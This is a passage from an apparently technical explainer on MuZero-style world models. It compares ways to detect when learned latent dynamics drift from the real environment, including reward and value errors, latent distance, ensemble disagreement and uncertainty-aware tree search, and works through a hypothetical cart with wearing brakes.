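Small objects are also hard to recover from the hidden states. Zhang's linear probes predicted the ball's vertical position in Breakout with an $R^2$ of only 0.58 for IRIS and 0.57 for DIAMOND, although both models learn to predict frames. The typical error was therefore about two thirds of the standard deviation of the ball's position. In Pong, which has a simpler screen, the probes located the ball much more accurately.

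Nor can reconstruction help with anything the sensors don't record, as with the temperature of the wax on the hotplate.

Finally, DreamerV3's policy learns from latent states, not from decoded frames, as *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) notes. The policy may rely on something the frame doesn't show, or ignore something it shows clearly. An auditor who sees a puddle in a decoded frame still has to change the latent state to find out whether the robot would respond to the puddle.

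## Detecting when the learned dynamics stop matching the environment

A model that was accurate in training can become wrong in use as machines wear out and surroundings change. One way to detect this is to predict the next latent state with the dynamics function $g$, encode the real observation with $h$ when it arrives, and compare the two states. In plain MuZero, however, the two can differ even when nothing is wrong, as de Vries and colleagues found with MountainCar agents that had learned the task.

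### Two ways to keep the paths together

Let $z_t$ be the latent state that $h$ computes from the observations up to time $t$, and let $\hat z_{t+k}$ be the one that $g$ reaches after $k$ unrolled steps from $z_t$. De Vries and colleagues tried two extra training terms. The first is a consistency loss, which penalises the distance between the two paths:

$$\omega\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lVert \hat z_{t+k}-z_{t+k}\rVert^2$$

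The weight ω scales the term. De Vries and colleagues blocked this term from changing the later encodings $z_{t+k}$, so training could reduce it only by moving the predictions towards the encodings. The second is a reconstruction loss, which decodes the predicted latent states and compares the results with the real observations.

Both terms brought the paths closer together, and the consistency loss did so more. Their effect on performance depended on the task. On Cart Pole, AlphaZero, which searches with the true simulator, solved the task consistently, while MuZero solved it in about 75 percent of runs. Neither term clearly helped, and performance dipped at the middle weight, ω = 0.1. On MountainCar, both terms sped up learning, especially the consistency loss, but all versions eventually performed equally well. De Vries and colleagues suggest that the terms help most when rewards are rare,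 because rewards and values then do little to shape the latent space early in training.

### Comparing predictions with what happened

The simplest alarm compares the reward that arrives with the one that the model predicted:

$$|r_{t+1}-\hat r_{t+1}|$$

An alarm that compares predicted rewards with actual ones needs the true reward while the system is in use. Many deployed systems don't receive it, because a simulator or a human grader supplied the rewards in training. The alarm also detects little when rewards are rare. In Go, the first reward that could differ from the prediction arrives when the game is over.

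The second alarm checks whether the value estimates at successive steps fit together:

$$\delta_t=r_{t+1}+\gamma v(z_{t+1})-v(z_t)$$

This *temporal-difference error* can change before any reward arrives, for example when a robot slides into a position from which it usually fails. But it changes little when the values of all states are off by the same amount. If every value is too high by 100 and the discount is 0.997, this adds only −0.3 to the error at each step. Chance events and the agent's own exploratory moves also produce temporal-difference errors, even when the model is accurate.

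A variant needs no reward. It compares the value of the predicted next latent state with the value of the encoded one, $|v(\hat z_{t+1})-v(z_{t+1})|$. Yue, Kang and colleagues (2022), in *Value-Consistent Representation Learning for Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, use a similar difference as a training loss, taken over all available actions. Their motivation was a model called SPR, which learns to make predicted latent states resemble encoded ones. On four control tasks and several Atari games, the values that SPR computed from its predicted states still differed consistently from the returns the agent really earned. (Some of that error may come from the value network and not the dynamics.)

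The third alarm is the distance between the latent states themselves:

$$\lVert \hat z_{t+1}-z_{t+1}\rVert$$

The distance between the predicted latent state and the encoding of the next observation can be computed as soon as that observation arrives, and it can react to a change that doesn't affect the value yet. The distance has no fixed scale, so an operator has to measure its normal range and set the alarm threshold above it. In plain MuZero, the normal distance may be large enough to hide small changes. None of the alarms in this section can detect a variable that the encoder drops until that variable affects the reward or something the encoder retains.

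### Disagreement among several models

The first three alarms need to see the outcome of an action. Other methods estimate the model's *epistemic uncertainty*, the part of its uncertainty that comes from having too little data, before the agent acts. The usual way is to train $M$ models from different random starting weights and measure how much their predicted values vary:

$$u(z,a)=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\big(\hat v_i-\bar v\big)^2$$

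Here $\hat v_i$ is model $i$'s estimate of the value of taking action $a$, and $\bar v$ is the average estimate. The estimates usually agree when the models have trained on plenty of similar data, and tend to differ where data are missing. Comparing values makes sense for MuZero because separately trained models may use unrelated coordinates for their latent states. Comparing predicted latent states directly would require a shared encoder.

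Measuring disagreement among $M$ models does not require observing an action's outcome, so it works for actions the agent is only considering, but the number of weights to train and store grows in proportion to $M$. Its main weakness is that all the models train on the same data with the same loss. If they all omit the same variable, they can agree completely and still be wrong.

### Disagreement between short and long predictions

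Filos, Vértes and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty*, get a similar signal from a single model. They estimate the value of the current state several times, each time unrolling the model to a different depth $k$:

$$\hat v^{k}=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma^{i-1}\hat r^{\,i}+\gamma^k v^k$$

The $k$-step value estimate with $k=0$ is the value network's estimate for the current state. With $k=5$, it is the sum of five predicted rewards and the value of the fifth predicted latent state. A correct model and value function give the same estimate at every depth, so the alarm is the standard deviation of the estimates across depths. Three estimates of 0.9 give an alarm of 0, while estimates of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7 give about 0.21.

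Filos and colleagues first tested the signal in a grid of 25 cells, leaving one corner cell out of the training data. The estimates disagreed more in that cell than in the cells the agent had visited. They then trained Muesli, an agent with a MuZero-style model, on five Procgen games for 100 million frames each. Disagreement was low on the training levels and higher on new ones. With more training levels, disagreement on the new levels fell and the agent scored better there. They also tested an explicit ensemble of five value networks, which behaved similarly, but they ran that comparison only once.

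This is good evidence that the signal responds to unfamiliar situations. But the results are averages over many states, and an operator would need to know how often a given threshold misses a dangerous state or raises a false alarm. Filos and colleagues also added fixed random networks to Muesli's value and reward outputs to make predictions for unvisited states vary more, so an unmodified MuZero may give a weaker signal.

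They also changed the grid environment by raising the probability that a random action replaces the agent's choice, from 10 to 50 percent. A policy that avoided disagreement still tended to stay away from the unfamiliar cell. This shows that avoiding disagreement can be useful after the dynamics change, but they didn't test whether disagreement could be used to detect the change.

Most of the other experiments used the estimates to improve performance. In one, a simulated walker received no reward for any step that would normally earn less than 0.5. The Dreamer agent scored 80 out of 1,000. Planning with the average of the estimates raised the score to 210, and adding a bonus for disagreement among them raised it to 330. Computing the bonus from an explicit ensemble of value functions instead gave 280, but with three runs each and standard errors of 50 to 70, the difference between the two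 bonuses means little. In a simplified Breakout, an agent that learned from the average of estimates at several depths scored 22.0, compared with 13.8 for one-step estimates and 4.2 for five-step estimates.

A model and value function can also agree and both be wrong. If both predicted 0 everywhere, their disagreement would be 0. Training on real data prevents this in familiar situations but not in new ones. Some methods deliberately train the two to agree, which could make disagreement a less reliable warning without making the predictions more accurate. Filos and colleagues consider it an advantage that their signal ignores noise irrelevant to rewards and values, but for the same reason it can't detect changes in a variable the model ignores.

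### Carrying uncertainty through the search

A tree search combines many predictions, so it can also combine their uncertainties. Oren, Spaan and colleagues (2022), in *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search*, store a variance for each predicted reward and value and pass these variances up the tree during backup. For a path of $l$ steps that gives the return estimate ν, the variance is

$$\operatorname{Var}[\nu]=\sum_{j=1}^{l}\gamma^{2(j-1)}\operatorname{Var}[\hat r^{\,j}]+\gamma^{2l}\operatorname{Var}[v^l]$$

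The discounts appear squared because multiplying a quantity by γ multiplies its variance by γ². Suppose γ is 0.9, the first reward is certain, the second has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the final value has a standard deviation of 0.5. The variance is 0.81 × 0.01 + 0.656 × 0.25 ≈ 0.172, so the standard deviation is about 0.41.

This formula assumes that the errors along a path are independent. For the $N$ paths that share an edge, Oren and colleagues drop that assumption, because the same networks produce all the predictions. They average the standard deviations:

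$$\sigma_Q=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}[\nu_i]}$$

If a second path has a standard deviation of 0.1, the result is about 0.26. Treating the two paths as independent would give 0.21, which is too low if they share errors. The search then uses $Q+\beta\sigma_Q$ instead of $Q$ in its selection rule. A positive β makes the agent favor uncertain actions, and a negative β makes it avoid them.

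The main tests used Deep Sea, a square grid in which the agent moves down one row per step, either to the left or to the right. The only large reward is in the bottom right corner, and every step toward it carries a small penalty. The table shows how many steps agents took to find the reward in a 40 by 40 grid, averaged over the runs that found it. The agents in the last column added an uncertainty estimate when choosing each move but didn't carry uncertainty through the search.

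| Model used in the search | With uncertainty in the search | Uncertainty only when choosing the move |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True simulator | 10,539 steps (94% of runs) | 22,801 steps (91%) |
| MuZero's value-equivalent model | 14,339 steps (100%) | 29,945 steps (57%) |
| Model trained to reconstruct states | 15,241 steps (95%) | 22,497 steps (85%) |

Without an uncertainty estimate, the agent never found the reward in 20 runs with each model. In a separate test, an AlphaZero agent using the method needed far fewer samples than the standard agent to find a short program that copies its input.

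For the value-equivalent model, the result comes with an important qualification. Oren and colleagues didn't estimate from MuZero's latent states how new a situation was. They ran the true environment alongside the search, followed the same actions in it, and counted how often the agent had visited the resulting real states. A deployed agent has no perfect copy of its environment to consult. (A network that did read the latent states estimated the uncertainty of the values at the ends of the paths.)

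The reconstructing model needed no such help because its predicted states resembled real ones. Its uncertainty was estimated with *random network distillation*, in which one network learns to imitate a fixed random network on the states and actions the agent has encountered. It imitates badly on unfamiliar inputs, so a large error indicates that an input is new. Uncertainty was therefore easier to estimate with a grounded model.

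These experiments tested exploration, where overestimating uncertainty mostly wastes time. Oren and colleagues propose a negative β for learning from recorded data, but they didn't test it. The formulas also leave out uncertainty about which state the model has reached. Oren and colleagues suggest treating everything after the first unfamiliar transition as maximally uncertain, though their agents explored well without doing so. A safety alarm may need this more, since one wrong transition can make every later prediction on the path irrelevant.

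### Worn brakes

A hypothetical cart carries parcels down a corridor to a loading bay. It earns a reward of 1 for stopping at the bay and −20 for hitting the barrier behind it. Each trip wears 0.01 mm off its brake pads, which are 10 mm thick when new. During training, a mechanic replaced the pads after every 400 trips, when they were down to 6 mm. The brakes work perfectly until the pads reach 2 mm, then fail completely. Brake wear never affected a reward in training, so the encoder kept the cart's speed and distance from the bay but dropped pad thickness.

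After deployment, nobody replaces the pads. From trip 401 they are thinner than they ever were in training, and after trip 800 they are 2 mm thick. On trip 801, the cart starts braking 6 metres from the bay at 3 metres per second. The model predicts that after one second the cart will be 3 metres away and moving at 2 metres per second. In fact it is 3 metres away and still moving at 3 metres per second, and it hits the barrier one second later.

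| Alarm | Trips 401 to 800 | Trip 801, one second before the crash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward error | Silent | Silent |
| Value error | Silent | Fires if the value network recognises the danger |
| Distance between predicted and encoded latent states | Silent | Fires |
| Disagreement among models or depths | Silent | May fire |
| Uncertainty in the search, estimated from latent states | Silent | May fire |
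| Novelty of the raw observation | Can fire if a sensor measures the pads | Can fire |

For 400 trips, no alarm that depends on the latent state can detect a change, because the latent states, actions and rewards are the same as with new pads. Just before the cart brakes on trip 801, the value estimates at all depths are 1 (ignoring discounting), so their standard deviation is 0, even though the true value is −20.

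Once the brakes fail, the latent distance changes first, because speed is a variable the encoder kept. If the latent state were just distance in metres and speed in metres per second, the latent distance would be 1. The value network's output would also reveal the problem if the network had learned that a cart this fast and this close will crash. But its training may never have included that situation, in which case it could return anything, including 1. The disagreement alarms might go off because the combination of speed and distance is unfamiliar.

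One second's warning is too late for braking, because even new brakes need 6 metres to stop the cart from this speed and only 3 are left. The alarm could prevent the crash only if the cart had another way to stop or steer clear.

Random network distillation on the raw observation bypasses the encoder, and it is the only alarm in the table that could fire hundreds of trips earlier. If the observation includes a reading of the pads' thickness, the alarm could detect values below 6 mm, though it might miss them if the reading is one number among thousands of pixels. It would also fire for new paint on the walls, and in this example for 400 trips on which the brakes worked perfectly, so operators might learn to ignore it. Decoded frames are a similar but rougher sign, since Guei and colleagues found them less accurate for unfamiliar positions. A thickness sensor with a fixed limit of, say, 4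 mm, like the coolant sensor on the delivery robot, would be simpler than either, but someone has to know in advance that brake pads matter.

Gradual failure is easier to catch. Suppose the brakes begin to weaken at 4 mm, so that after one second the cart is moving at 2.1 metres per second instead of 2. The cart brakes a little longer, still stops in time and earns its reward of 1, so the reward error stays at 0 and the value error stays close to 0. But the latent distance rises to 0.1. If it is normally about 0.03, an operator could notice the change many trips before the first crash. This works only if the encoder preserves small differences in speed, which a value-equivalent encoder need not do when both speeds lead to the same value.

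### Telling harmless drift from a real change

A large latent distance isn't always a problem. De Vries and colleagues tested this by letting their MountainCar agents see the real state only every so many steps and rely on unrolled latent states in between. All versions, including plain MuZero, kept solving the task with up to 10 steps between observations, although training had unrolled the model for only three. One version with a consistency loss kept solving it with up to 200. The test had a single repetition, but it suggests that unrolled states can remain useful after they have drifted away from the encoded ones. The earlier *VPFlow* results suggest the same, since forcing its predicted states closer to the encoded ones lowered its success rate.

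Whether an error matters depends on its direction as well as its size. Suppose the value is 50 times the first number in the latent state and ignores the second. An error of 0.1 in the first number changes the value by 5, while an error of 10 in the second changes nothing. Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, gives a condition under which a small distance is enough:

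$$|V(z)-V(z')|\le L\lVert z-z'\rVert$$

If this holds for every pair of states, a small distance guarantees a small difference in value, provided $L$ isn't too large. In the example, $L$ is 50. Jiang points out that the relevant $V$ is the learned model's value function, not the environment's, so researchers can examine it directly.

An operator could therefore compute the value and policy from both the predicted and the encoded latent state and treat the drift as harmless if the results match. This is reasonable if the operator cares only about reward, but the operator would also dismiss the gradually weakening brakes, because 2 and 2.1 metres per second give the same value and nearly the same actions. The time at which the drift appeared is a better clue. Drift that was already present in testing probably comes from the model, while drift that starts to grow after months of use suggests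 that something in the environment has changed.

It may also help to track the average direction of the error. *Towards Unraveling and Improving Generalization in World Models* (Fang, Du and colleagues, 2025) presents a mathematical analysis of Dreamer-type models during training. It suggests that modest latent errors that average out to zero can make an agent more robust, while errors with a steady bias can destabilise learning. The paper doesn't study alarms in deployed agents, but a growing bias in one direction would be a sensible thing to look for.

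### What consistency losses add

Many of MuZero's successors train with a consistency loss, which should keep the latent distance small in familiar situations and so makes a large distance a more useful warning sign. According to Yue and colleagues, EfficientZero added SPR's version of this loss to MuZero and was the first agent to exceed human performance on a standard Atari test with little training data. Voelcker and colleagues explain that such losses let a model learn meaningful transitions before its value estimates are accurate, which helps when rewards are rare.

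SPR's loss compares only the directions of the two latent vectors:

$$-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\hat z_{t+k}\cdot z_{t+k}}{\lVert\hat z_{t+k}\rVert\,\lVert z_{t+k}\rVert}$$

A cosine-similarity loss ignores the lengths of the latent vectors it compares. If a cart's latent state were its distance and speed, this loss would score (3, 2) and (1.5, 1) as a perfect match, although the cart is half as far away and half as fast in the second state. A squared-error loss would distinguish the two states.

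Neither version requires the encoder to keep information about the brake pads. The loss compares a prediction with an encoding, and if the encoder drops the pads, there is nothing about them to predict. The cart's model could have a consistency loss of 0 while its brakes worked. Mapping every observation to the same vector would also give a perfect match. The reward, value and policy terms make the encoder preserve variables that affect them, but do nothing to preserve the others. Adding a decoder gives the encoder some reason to keep a visible pad gauge, but only a weak one if the gauge covers just a few pixels.

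With random events, a consistency loss can even favour dropping information. Jiang shows this for a loss that trains the encoder and the latent dynamics together to make the encoded next states as probable as possible. The expected loss has two parts:

$$\mathbb E[\text{loss}]=H(p)+\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,\hat p)$$

Here $p$ is the true distribution of the next latent state and $\hat p$ is the model's prediction. The first term, the entropy, measures how random the next latent state is, and it depends on what information the encoder keeps. The second term measures the model's error.

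Suppose the cart's brakes squeal at random on 10 percent of stops. Even with a perfect model, an encoder that keeps the squeal has a loss of at least 0.33 per stop because the squeals are unpredictable, while one that drops it can reach 0. If squealing becomes more common as the pads wear down, this loss favours discarding an early warning sign. De Vries and colleagues blocked the loss from changing the target encodings, which removes the most direct incentive to simplify them but doesn't add a reason to keep the squeal.

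A high prediction error may mean that the model is wrong or that the environment is random, and the error alone isn't enough to tell which. Comparing the error with its usual level helps distinguish the two, as long as the amount of randomness hasn't changed.

When transitions are random, a deterministic model's consistency loss also conflicts with accurate values, except in the linear case that Voelcker and colleagues identified. Suppose the next encoding is −1 or 1 with equal probability. The consistency loss is lowest for a prediction of 0. If the value is $3z+2$, this prediction has a value of 2, the average of the two possible values, −1 and 5. If the value is $z^2$, the prediction has a value of 0, while both possible next states have a value of 1. With either value function, the latent distance is 1 at every step, even though the prediction minimizes the loss.

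### Two counterexamples to relying on rewards

Predicting rewards avoids one problem with latent losses, because the encoder can't change the rewards the model has to predict. But Jiang shows that a loss based on multi-step reward predictions, as in MuZero, has other problems.

His first counterexample has random transitions. An agent moves to room A or room C with equal probability and then chooses left or right. In A, left pays 1 and right pays 0, and in C the rewards are reversed. A wrong model predicts that the agent always reaches a third room, B, where both actions pay 0.5. When the agent collects data by acting at random, the true model has an average squared reward error of 0.5, because the room it samples differs from the one the agent reached half the time. The wrong model has an error of only 0.25, yet it gives the best policy a value of 0.5 instead of 1. Squared reward error favors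 low-variance predictions, which is also why MuZero's value loss is uncalibrated for sampling models. For an alarm, this means that a lower reward error doesn't necessarily indicate a better model.

The environment in the second counterexample is deterministic. An episode lasts $H$ steps, and only the last action affects the reward, which is 1 for left and 0 for right. A wrong model keeps track of the whole sequence of actions and predicts the same rewards, except that it predicts 100 if the agent goes right at every step. An agent that acts at random in episodes of 20 steps will do this about once in a million episodes. Until then, the reward error is 0 in every episode. A planner that finds the predicted 100 will go right at every step and get a reward of 0.

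The latent distance could reveal this error much sooner. In the real environment, left and right lead to the same next observation, so an encoder that reads only the current observation gives the same latent state for both. The wrong model has to predict different latent states, because they must record which action the agent took. At least one prediction won't match the encoding, and this should show up within the first few episodes. However, an encoder that also receives past actions, as MuZero's does in Atari, could record the same history, and then the predicted and encoded states might match perfectly.
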